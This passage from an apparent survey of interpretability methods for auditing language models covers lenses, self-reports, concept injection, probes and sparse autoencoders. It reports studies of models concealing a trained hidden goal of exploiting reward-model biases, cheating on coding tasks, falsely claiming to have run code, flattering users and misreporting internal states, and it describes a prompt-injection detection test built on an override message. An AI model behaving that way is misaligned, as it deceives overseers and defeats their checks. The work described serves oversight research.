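A lens can often be reused after fine-tuning. Belrose and colleagues fitted one on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. On assistant conversations, it matched Vicuna's output about as well as a lens fitted on Vicuna. On general text, the loss was at most 0.3 bits per byte. An auditor can therefore use the same lens before and after fine-tuning, which rules out refitting as the cause of a changed reading.

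The team also tested whether the lens relies on directions that the model uses. They searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then repeated the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Then they removed each direction from the model's activations and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions with more influence on the lens's output also tended to have more influence on the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found no direction that influenced the lens but not the model.

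In another test, on Pythia 160M, they took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the values along them with values from a different text. The lens's output and the model's output tended to shift in similar ways, especially in later layers. The agreement was somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer.

These results rule out a lens that depends on features the model ignores, but they do not show that the lens identifies the concept a layer represents. A direction that only signals "the answer will be a colour" would influence both the lens and the model, and would pass both tests.

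### Three lenses on the same prompts

Gurnee and colleagues tested which concepts the lenses identify on six sets of prompts: questions with an unstated intermediate step (multihop), associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, poetry, and text with typos. Each prompt requires the model to compute a known concept that appears in neither the input nor the predicted output. Each concept is a single token, and the researchers chose one position in each prompt to examine.

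A concept counts as recovered at $k$ if it is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. The researchers plotted the share of recovered concepts against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so a lens that always ranks the concept first would score 1. Because of the logarithm, improving a concept's best rank from 100 to 10 raises the score as much as improving it from 10 to 1.

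The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on the multihop and association prompts and large on the other four sets. The tuned lens came last, and it recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry prompts. In those two sets, the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that favours the next token is unlikely to show the concept.

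On the earlier question about the colour of Mars, where the Jacobian lens showed "Mars" before "red", the tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards. "Mars" appeared lower in its list in some layers, so an auditor who already has a tuned lens should look beyond the first entry.

The researchers then compared how much each lens's directions affect the model's output. On the multihop prompts, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing the direction from either other lens. Swapping one intermediate concept for another also produced the matching new answer substantially more often with the Jacobian lens, on all three sizes of Claude they tested.

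The order reversed when the task was to match the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the Jacobian lens was worst.

The team that invented the Jacobian lens also designed this comparison, and prompts with a single-token intermediate suit the lens. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda nevertheless finds the comparison persuasive, but he notes that most of the measured advantage comes from including later tokens, since versions of the lens that measure effects at only one position beat the logit lens only mildly. The scores may understate the benefit in earlier layers, because a concept counts even if the lens finds it only in a late layer, where the logit lens also works well.

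A smaller test on another model gave a less clear result. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for the truth inside Minerva-7B in 29 cases. The Jacobian lens found it in 25 and the logit lens in 21. Only the Jacobian lens succeeded in the four cases where the two differed, but four are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.125). The Jacobian lens was no better than the logit lens for changing the model's output, which conflicts with the results on Claude. An auditor who only wants to intervene on a new model could try the logit lens first, since it needs no fitting.

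### A constant that looks like a prediction

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens matches the model's output better than the logit lens does. Gurnee and colleagues traced nearly all of this difference to the bias vector, which is the same for every input. When they removed the bias, the two readouts became nearly the same. The matrix contributed almost nothing at these layers, where the two lenses' directions for the same token had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions).

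A constant can improve the score. In the toy model, the logit lens ranks "Mars" first for the activation (0.2, 0.1) and "red" first for (0.1, 0.3). Adding a bias of (0, 3) changes the vectors to (0.2, 3.1) and (0.1, 3.3), and "red" comes first for both. If the model usually ends with "red", the lens with the bias will match the model's output more often, even though the lens's top token no longer depends on the activation.

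In a real model, the best constant guess is a list of tokens common in all kinds of text. An early-layer reading from a tuned lens can therefore look fluent and score well while containing almost no information about the prompt. An auditor can detect this by subtracting the bias and checking how much the reading changes.

### Why a regression finds the answer too early

In the middle layers, the tuned lens responds to the prompt but shows the answer instead of the intermediate step. The bias does not explain this. Nanda's review explains it by comparing the tuned lens to a linear regression and the Jacobian lens to a derivative.

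Suppose a middle-layer value $x$ is 2 when the model is representing Mars and 0 otherwise. The final layer gives "Mars" a score of $x$. Later layers also compute the colour, which the middle layer does not yet contain. They give "red" a score of 3 if $x$ is above 1 and 0 otherwise.

| Middle-layer value | Final "Mars" score | Final "red" score |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x = 2$ | 2 | 3 |

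A regression fits the straight line that best predicts each final score from $x$. The line for "Mars" has a slope of 1, and the line for "red" has a slope of 1.5, since it must pass through both points. At $x = 2$, the regression gives "red" a score of 3 and "Mars" a score of 2. These are the model's final scores, with "red" ranked first.

A derivative measures the effect of a very small change in $x$. Raising $x$ from 2 to 2.01 raises "Mars" by 0.01 and leaves "red" at 3, because $x$ was already above the threshold. A small change near $x = 0$ doesn't change "red" either. The average slope is therefore 1 for "Mars" and 0 for "red", and multiplying $x = 2$ by these slopes gives 2 for "Mars" and 0 for "red". This is a wrong forecast, since "red" is actually 3, but it correctly describes the middle layer.

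Training the tuned lens minimizes KL divergence instead of the squared error used in ordinary regression, but both objectives favor using anything that predicts the output.

The example depends on $x$ being only 0 or 2. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* proves that the average derivative equals the regression slope when activations follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). Suppose instead that $x$ has such a distribution, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and that "red" rises steeply but smoothly at the threshold. Many values of $x$ then lie close to the threshold, where a small push changes "red". The average derivative for "red" is about 1.2, the same as the regression slope. At $x = 2$ the Jacobian lens would give "red" 2.4 and "Mars" 2, so it too would show the answer too early.

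Real activations are not Gaussian, and the two slopes differ. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* found that on Qwen3-8B the gap shrinks from the earlier layers towards the output. The paper judges the Jacobian lens against the best linear prediction of future outputs, so it treats the gap as an error. Nanda treats the gap as the reason the lens works. His standard is more useful to an auditor who wants to see steps the model doesn't write out, because a perfect forecast of the output would show only the answer.

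### Tasks that suit a trained lens

Sometimes an auditor does want a forecast of the model's output, for example to find the layer where its answer settles. Belrose and colleagues gave models prompts that contained wrongly labelled examples. For most models and tasks, the tuned lens's prediction from some earlier layer was more accurate than the model's final answer, so the wrong examples reduced accuracy partly in the later layers. The logit lens could not show this on BLOOM or GPT-Neo because its predictions from their early layers were too poor.

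They also used the tuned lens to detect prompt injections. They gave Pythia 12B nine sets of test questions, with and without an added message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. For each prompt they recorded the probability of every possible answer at every layer, then trained standard anomaly detectors on the normal prompts only. With the tuned lens, detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of the nine sets. On one of those five, the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, one detector scored 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens, where 0.5 is chance.

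A simpler detector, which measured how unusual the activation at one middle layer was, did about as well without any lens. It matched the tuned lens on those five sets, did better on two of the others, and was clearly worse on only one. But the lens also shows the model's candidate answers at each layer, which may help an auditor understand a flagged prompt.

Another possible use is reading models that reason without writing anything down. CODI trains a model to reason in a short series of vectors before it answers. One test problem describes a team of 3 that recruits 5 members, after which each member recruits 2 more. On a CODI version of Llama 3.2 1B that used six vectors, the logit lens showed the intermediate values 8 and 16 at the third and fifth vectors. Replacing these vectors with ones from problems with different intermediate values lowered the model's accuracy, so the model was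 using them.

A tuned lens fitted on ordinary text showed the number 10 at the first, third and fifth vectors, but the logit lens did not. The correct answer is 24, since 8 members recruit 16 more, but the experimenter counted the 10 as the final answer and concluded that only the tuned lens could read it. The 10 could be a wrong answer the model was going to give, or an artifact of the lens. A lens fitted on the reasoning vectors themselves did worse and mostly repeated the final layer.

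The logit lens was enough to read the intermediate values. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) also uses it on CODI, tracking the probability of the correct intermediate value across the vectors. A gradual rise suggests step-by-step computation, while an unusually early one suggests a shortcut. An early rise would be harder to interpret with a tuned lens, because the lens itself can make an answer appear earlier.

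### The template lens

Gurnee and colleagues built the template lens to read words that take several tokens to write. They started from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages in which that word would come next, without using the word itself. The researchers ran the subject model on the passages, saved the activation at the last position, and averaged these activations to get $\mu_w$. The template for the word is

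$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all words, $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations vary in each direction, and $\lambda I$ is a small term that keeps the calculation stable. The formula gives less weight to directions that vary a lot. Suppose that, before "blackmail", the first number of an activation is 2 above average and the second is 1 above average. If the two vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.5, the template is (2/4, 1/0.5), or (0.5, 2), ignoring $\lambda I$. The second number counts for more because a rise of 1 in it is rarer than a rise of 2 in the first. To read an activation, the auditor compares it with every template and ranks the words.

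On a transcript in which a model plans blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext", while the template lens showed "blackmail". After the researchers swapped the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven, the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as "German" instead of "Russian". Swapping the directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not have this effect. Over 126 multihop prompts, the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as the hidden word grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about the same.

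The template lens has some of the tuned lens's problems, because it also learns from what tends to come next. In early layers, it sometimes shows the answer before the intermediate step. A few words rank high on many unrelated transcripts, and the researchers delete them from the list. When the model's next word is on the list, that word appears in the template lens's top ten at the final layer only 67% of the time. The lens also requires a few hundred runs of the model for each word.

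Gong and colleagues compared the template lens with their Concept Lens on the same prompts. The template lens put the right phrase in the top ten 21.7% of the time. The Concept Lens did so 36.6% of the time, and 54.5% when it was built on the R-lens instead of the Jacobian lens. The template lens is therefore most useful when an auditor already has a list of words to look for, and a word missing from its output is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

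### Choosing a lens for the question

The tuned lens is the best of the three for finding when a model settles on an answer. The Jacobian lens is better for finding an intermediate step that the model doesn't write out, and the logit lens is a reasonable substitute in the later middle layers. In the last few layers all three lenses show the next token, so their agreement there is little evidence about the model's reasoning.

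This choice can change the conclusion of an audit. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared models' written reasoning with what their activations contained. One question asks for the mother of Hailey Bieber's spouse, so the intermediate step is "Justin Bieber". The main measurements used probes. In 32% to 54% of cases on this type of question, depending on the model, the written reasoning named an intermediate person or thing that the probe did not find. Hong and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had taken a shortcut to its answer.

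They used the tuned lens as a second way to look for the intermediate step. If the tuned lens doesn't show the step, the model may have taken a shortcut, or the lens may have shown the next token instead. Running the Jacobian lens at the same positions would help distinguish these two cases.

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, reduced the number of parameters in trained lenses by restricting how far each matrix can depart from the identity. On the smallest GPT-2, their standard setting needed 16.7% of the usual matrix parameters, and the average KL divergence rose from 0.543 to 0.600. This let them fit 482 lenses to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, covering the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. They found that the components where a behaviour is easiest to see are not always the ones where changing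 the activation has the most effect. An auditor choosing where to intervene can therefore use a lens to pick candidates, but still has to test each one by editing its activation.

It also helps to try more than one lens at every layer. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied Huginn-3.5B, which passes its activations through the same four blocks many times. On arithmetic questions, the logit lens gave words such as "friendships" and "unity" after the fourth block. When the team passed the same activation through the model's own two closing blocks before the unembedding matrix, they got digits. After the first block, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the readout through the closing blocks gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". An auditor using only one of these readouts could have missed the digits after one of these blocks and taken its activations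 for noise.

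## Asking the model to report on itself

The lenses replace a model's later layers with a fixed matrix. When an auditor asks the model a question instead, the later layers turn the activation into an answer, which can be a whole sentence. But a fluent answer can also come from the visible text, explanations people have written, or training in how the model should talk about itself. Most research on self-reports tries to separate these sources from the model's internal state.

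### Two ways to ask

The simplest procedure is to ask the model a question in the conversation, such as "Why did you give that answer?" While the model processes the question, its attention layers can copy information from the activations at earlier positions, so the answer can draw on what the model computed there. The answer can also draw on the earlier text, which any other reader of the transcript could use just as well.

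Two methods from 2024, SelfIE and Patchscopes, hand the model a saved activation to describe:

1. Run the model on a text and save one activation.
2. Write a second prompt that asks for a description of something, with a placeholder token where that thing would be named.
3. Run the same model on the second prompt, but replace the placeholder's vector with the saved activation in one of the first layers.
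4. Let the model continue, and read the description.

This method needs no training, but it puts a middle-layer vector where the model normally receives a vector for a word. The result therefore depends on how much the researcher scales the middle-layer vector.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used SelfIE to describe directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.1-8B. They tried five scales, from one to fifty times the original size, and kept the best description. A language model then scored the descriptions against reference labels. SelfIE got 40.1 out of 100, a fine-tuned copy of Llama got 76.2, and copying the label of the most similar direction in the training data got 58.5. The gap between SelfIE and the fine-tuned copy was smaller, at 36.4 against 45.1, on a score for how well a description predicts where the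 direction is active. SelfIE is now mainly a baseline for methods that train the describing model.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

An auditor can't score a report about an internal state without knowing what that state is. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, got around this by adding a known concept to a model's activations while leaving the text unchanged. The method, concept injection, has four steps:

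1. Ask the model "Tell me about bread", save the activation just before its answer, and subtract the average activation for other words. The result is a vector for "bread".
2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject thoughts into the model's activations, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
3. Add the vector at one layer from just before the question until the end of the answer.
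4. Repeat the question without the vector to count false alarms.

Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when it was injected at the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought.

With these rates, an auditor learns much more from a "yes" than from a "no". Suppose researchers inject a concept on half the trials, and the model reports 20% of the injections and never raises a false alarm. Every "yes" is then correct, but a "no" lowers the chance that there was an injection only from 50% to 44%.

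In the successful trials, Claude reported the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. Lindsey also checked whether the vectors simply make a model more likely to say "yes" by adding them during unrelated questions whose normal answer is "no". The rate of "yes" did not rise. The detection rate was still 18% when the prompt let Claude talk about any concept if it detected nothing, which is evidence against the possibility that Claude claimed detections in order to talk about the injected concept.

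The result depends heavily on the explanation at the start of the conversation. Without it, when Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", 2 of 50 answers suggested that Claude had recognized the injection. An auditor looking for an unexpected state would usually be closer to this situation, because they would not know what to tell the model to look for.

Even a successful report can contain invented details. After Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Claude connected it with loudness or shouting and also described it as "overly intense". The experiment confirms that Claude detected the vector and roughly identified its meaning, but Claude may have embellished when it described how the injection felt.

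### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Detecting an injection and naming the injected concept seem to be separate abilities. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on up to 53.9% of the trials with a usable answer, but it named the right concept on at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple".

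Lederman and Mahowald found that Qwen's wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept, although they should have been related if Qwen could partly read it. They concluded that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is. They attributed the correct guesses to the injection itself, since adding a vector for "bread" also makes the model more likely to write "bread". An auditor should therefore trust a report that something is wrong more than the explanation that follows it.

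The choice of control questions also mattered. Injection rarely changed Qwen's answers to plain factual questions. But when the control questions resembled the one about detecting an injection, Qwen said on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These figures come from one of the settings where detection worked best, and Qwen still reported detecting an injection more often than it made either false claim. At many other layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself.

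Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, asked models to locate an injected concept rather than answer a yes-or-no question. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label or "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own text as a clue. Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position on 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing among the positions. When the injection was a random direction of the same size, accuracy was below chance, so a large change to an activation was not enough for the models to locate it.

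False alarms varied widely with the labels. On trials without an injection, Llama correctly answered "none" 97% of the time when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, but only 13% of the time when they were digits in random order. A false-alarm rate measured with one version of a question may therefore not hold for another.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two groups of attention heads, the separate units within an attention layer. One group affects whether the model reports a change, and the other helps select the position. When they reset the first group to its values from a run without an injection, the model mostly stopped reporting positions, even though the second group still supplied the position. So the model can answer "none" while some of its components carry the correct position.

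Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar effect with the logit lens. On trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but it fell again in the last layers. A denial can therefore be a reason to look at the middle layers.

### The part of a concept that can reach a report

Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured which part of a representation can influence a report. They asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. In one example, the J-lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. Swapping the J-lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" made Claude say it had been thinking of rugby.

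The researchers repeated this in 14 categories, always swapping in an item that was not among Claude's ten most likely answers. They counted a swap as successful if the new item reached the top five. Then they built a concept vector for each item using Lindsey's method and split it into the J-space part, which is a combination of a few J-lens vectors, and the remainder.

| What the researchers swapped | New item reached the top five |
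|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% of trials |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% of trials |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% of trials |

The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of a concept vector's variance. When the researchers also kept the relevant J-lens values fixed in all later processing, the success rate for the remainder fell from 5% to zero. The remainder's small effect had apparently come from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space. The results were similar when the researchers injected the vectors and asked Claude whether it detected a thought.

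The 88% partly follows from the method, because J-lens vectors are defined as directions that make the model more likely to output a word. The researchers also scaled all the swaps to the same size. The J-space part has 6–7% of the variance and so only about a quarter of the vector's length, which means the scaling made it much larger than normal. The 5% is more informative, because the remainder was already close to full size and still had almost no effect.

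A model can therefore report only part of what it computes. Most of a concept's representation doesn't affect the model's reports, but other processing may still use it. A model may therefore honestly deny having information that it is using. The evidence comes from short answers about concepts with one-token names, so the findings may not hold for other kinds of content.

The same paper suggests that some wrong guesses may not be random. When the researchers injected nothing but started Claude's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, the most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" while Claude was reading the question, so the word did reflect something in Claude's activations, even though the claim of an injection was false.

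### Three ways a report goes wrong

Sometimes the model has no access to the process that the auditor asks about. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude read a sentence and had to give the word that came to mind, but Lindsey filled in an unrelated answer such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected a vector for "bread" into the activations before the answer, Claude tended to say it had meant the word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The true cause was Lindsey's edit, which Claude had no access to.

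*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers gave models multiple-choice examples where the correct answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option in new questions, but they generally gave other reasons for their choices.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can also come from human text. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum while a parallel path works out the last digit from the 6 and the 9, and together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

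Anthropic suggests that this happens because Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own method for doing the calculations. Nothing in that training would have linked the explanation to the method. The explanation also describes a correct way to add the numbers, so an auditor could easily accept it.

Finally, training can give a model a reason to misreport or a habit of doing so. The same Anthropic article mentions a version of Claude that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the models that score its answers during training. It tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found signs of the goal in its activations.

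Ordinary safety training may have a milder effect of this kind. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) suggests that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse requests. Gemma3-27B could detect many more injected concepts than it reported. When the researchers removed the direction linked to refusal from the model, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

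### Telling the failures apart

All three failures can produce the same false sentence, so an auditor has to change something and ask again to tell them apart. The auditor can start by editing the internal state that the report is supposed to describe. If the report stays the same when the state changes, it was not based on that state. For example, an auditor could disrupt the path that computes the last digit of the sum. If Claude then gave a wrong sum but still described carrying the 1, its explanation would not be based on the calculation.

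The auditor can check for a borrowed explanation by asking a different model how someone might have got the answer. If that model gives the same textbook account without having done the sum, then the account can be produced without access to the first model's activations. An invented reason, like the one for "bread", isn't based on a standard text and would probably vary more when the auditor repeats the question.

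Misreporting is the more likely explanation if the auditor can get the information another way. The auditor can look for it with a lens, remove the refusal direction, or ask in a setting where the model is less likely to withhold it. A clear change in the answer suggests that the model had the information and something kept it out of the report. It does not show that the model intended to deceive, since a learned habit of denial would give the same result.

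Each of these tests needs control trials, because a change that makes a model more talkative can also make it less accurate. In an extreme case, the version of Gemma3-27B without chat training claimed to detect an injection on about 40% of trials with one and 42.3% of trials without one, so its claims carried no information. If no method gets the model to report the information, the auditor cannot tell whether the model lacks access to it or is hiding it.

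### Whether a model knows itself better than another model does

One way to test the privileged access hypothesis is to have a model predict its own behaviour, as Binder, Chua and colleagues did in *Looking Inward* (2024). For example, they asked a model what the second character of its answer to a given prompt would be, then ran the prompt to check. The model had to predict this without writing out any reasoning.

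Before fine-tuning, models predicted their own behaviour about as well as they would have by always guessing the most common answer. The team then fine-tuned Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same kind of examples about Llama. On new types of prompt, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o reached 49.4% on itself and Llama 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training data did not close the gap.

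Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further fine-tuning that included no questions about itself. The model's predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. They suggest that a model briefly simulates its answer inside the network, then reads off the property in question. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write.

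Llama did not have this advantage when predicting whether it would change its answer under pressure from a user, a question that matters more for audits. Its predictions were 74.5% accurate, while GPT-4o's predictions about Llama were 76.5% accurate.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so Llama may predict itself better just because it resembles itself more than GPT-4o does. Their test compares two measurements on pairs of sentences, of which only one is grammatical. The direct measurement uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$:

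$$\Delta\text{Direct} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

The other measurement, ΔMeta, comes from asking the model which sentence is better English and comparing the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". If models can introspect, a model's ΔMeta should match its own ΔDirect better than it matches the ΔDirect of a near-identical model, such as one trained the same way from a different random start.

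Song and colleagues tested 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters and found that models had no advantage in reporting on themselves. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity predicted. Both the models' answers and their probabilities judged grammar well, so the models had understood the question, but the two methods often disagreed on individual sentences. The models had not been trained to predict themselves, so such training might still help.

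The result on sampling temperature, mentioned earlier, is also negative. In the experiments in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models had to write factual or crazy sentences about subjects such as elephants and unicorns. Any reader, including the model itself, can judge the temperature from how strange the sentence looks. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), a different model given the same prompt and output estimated the temperature just as accurately.

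Li and colleagues asked about internal computations instead of outputs. They trained several models to describe directions in Llama-3.1-8B, using labels from existing interpretability tools as the correct answers. The next table shows how well the descriptions matched these labels and how well descriptions of full activations predicted where the model was active in the same way. Higher scores are better in both columns.

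| Model that wrote the descriptions | Match with labels | Score on full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The larger Llama got these scores only after extra training to convert the smaller model's activations into its own format. Without that training, it scored 12.6 on full activations. Li and colleagues see the results as evidence of privileged access, because Llama-3.1-8B beat a much larger model at explaining itself. They found similar advantages when models predicted the effect of changing an activation or removing part of the input.

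But Llama-3-8B did just as well as Llama-3.1-8B, so the advantage seems to come from using a similar format for activations, not from being the same model. That similarity may be enough for an auditor, because a closely related model could read the subject model's activations without having had any recent training that taught the subject to hide something.

### Training a model to report on itself

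Developers mostly train models to be right about the outside world and rarely check what models say about themselves. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) describes an attempt to change this by adding a new role, the observer, to the open model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer works alongside the assistant, the role that talks to users, and its only task is to answer questions about the assistant correctly.

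The observer uses the same weights as the assistant and has access to the activations that produced the assistant's answer. Auditors can question it before an answer, to predict what the assistant will do, or afterwards, to find out what it did. Its replies do not enter the assistant's conversation. Training had two stages:

1. The observer learned from examples. Some asked about typical features of the assistant's next answer, which the researchers determined by sampling five answers. Others showed an answer that the assistant had written under a secret instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and asked the observer to describe the behaviour without seeing the instruction.
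2. The observer learned by trial and error to reason before answering. It had to estimate how a change to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour, or pick out the assistant's likely answer from alternatives based on other models' answers. Comparison with the assistant's real behaviour determined its reward.

Throughout both stages, additional training kept the assistant's own answers close to those of the original model.

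The researchers then tested the observer on problems it had not been trained on, including flattery, lies under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and false claims of having run code. In the flattery test, they first asked the assistant whether the author of a story had behaved badly. In one case it answered "no" in 14 of 15 samples. When the user added that they thought the author was in the wrong, it answered "yes" in 4 of 5. The observer received only the second version of the conversation and had to determine whether the user's opinion had changed the answer.

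The main score, AUROC, is the chance that a method gives a higher suspicion score to a random case of bad behaviour than to a random harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5. The researchers compared the observer with an activation oracle and other methods. They also tested how well each method could predict features of the assistant's next answer.

| Method | Average AUROC on five oversight tests | Accuracy in predicting the next answer |
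|---|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 | 63% |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 | 71% |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 | 58% |
| A larger model reading the transcript | 0.828 | 48% |

The observer was clearly better at detecting bad behaviour, and the oracle was better at prediction. The oracle may have had an advantage because the prediction questions came from the same project that had trained it, partly on predicting behaviour. The observer scored best when it answered without written reasoning. When it reasoned first, its average fell to 0.823, about the same as the larger model's average when reading the transcript.

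Training the observer also improved the assistant's own reports. The retrained assistant scored 0.892 when questioned directly, up from 0.776. Its ability to report on itself may have carried over from the observer, or its behaviour may have become easier to recognize. The larger model reading the transcript improved only from 0.828 to 0.848, which suggests that easier recognition was not the main reason.

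These scores could still reflect learned answers instead of access to internal states. The researchers checked every training answer against observable behaviour, so the observer may have learned only what this assistant tends to do. For example, if it has learned that Qwen often gives in to users, it can predict flattery without reading any activations.

To test this, the researchers trained two larger models from other families on the same data. These models scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing weights with the assistant helps. But they differ from Qwen in many other ways, so the objection that Song and colleagues raised against the earlier prediction experiments applies here too. A close relative of Qwen3.6-27B would be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include one.

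Some training seems to teach more than a fixed set of answers. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to report briefly injected concepts, and the model correctly named "volcano", which had not been part of that training. The observer's developers suggest a similar test, in which an auditor injects a concept into the assistant's activations, leaves the transcript unchanged, and checks whether the observer's answer changes. They have not yet run this test or tried the observer on a model with a deliberately hidden goal.

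## Training probes and feature dictionaries, and testing whether the model uses what they find

A model may not report what it represents, even if it can. Probes and sparse autoencoders do not depend on the model's answers, because researchers train them directly on its activations. But their results depend on how they were trained as well as on the model. A probe sorts activations into the categories given by its training labels, while a sparse autoencoder learns features that let it reconstruct each activation in its training data from only a few of them.

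### How to train a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Run the model on many statements and save the activation at one layer and position, such as the last token.
2. Label each activation "true" or "false".
3. Fit a classifier to most of the labelled activations.
4. Measure its accuracy on the remaining ones, which it has not seen.

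A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant $b$:

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights, and $g$ turns the score into a probability. If training gives $w$ = (2, −1) and $b$ = −1, the activation (2, 1) gets a score of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of "true". The activation (0, 2) gets a score of −3, which corresponds to about 5%. The weights also form a direction, which researchers can remove from an activation or add to it. A simpler way to get such a direction is to subtract the average "false" activation from the average "true" one.

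A nonlinear probe has one or more hidden layers between the activation and the answer, so it can find properties that depend on nonlinear combinations of the activation's values. It can also compute more of the answer itself.

The researcher's categories limit both kinds. A probe for truth will assign a probability of being true to every activation, including one from a recipe or a question. If the model instead divides statements into "widely believed" and "disputed", the probe may still score well, and the researcher won't be able to tell the difference from its output.

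### How to train a feature dictionary

Sparse autoencoders need no labels. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions. A model can do this by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time.

An encoder turns the activation $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero. A decoder multiplies each entry by that entry's direction and adds up the results to get $\hat{x}$, a reconstruction of the activation. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training loss:

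$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\right]$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the entries of $z$, which cannot be negative, multiplied by the penalty weight $\lambda$. Some newer versions instead fix the number of entries that can be active at once.

Suppose a dictionary has the directions "Mars" = (1, 0) and "red" = (0, 1), and the activation is (1.2, 1.6). These two entries together rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of $(1.2 + 1.6)\lambda = 2.8\lambda$. A third entry with the direction (0.6, 0.8) rebuilds it exactly on its own, with a penalty of only $2\lambda$. If "Mars" and "red" often occur together in the training text, the dictionary can lower its loss by adding an entry for the pair, even if the model's later layers read the two numbers separately. The features a dictionary learns therefore depend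 partly on its training text.

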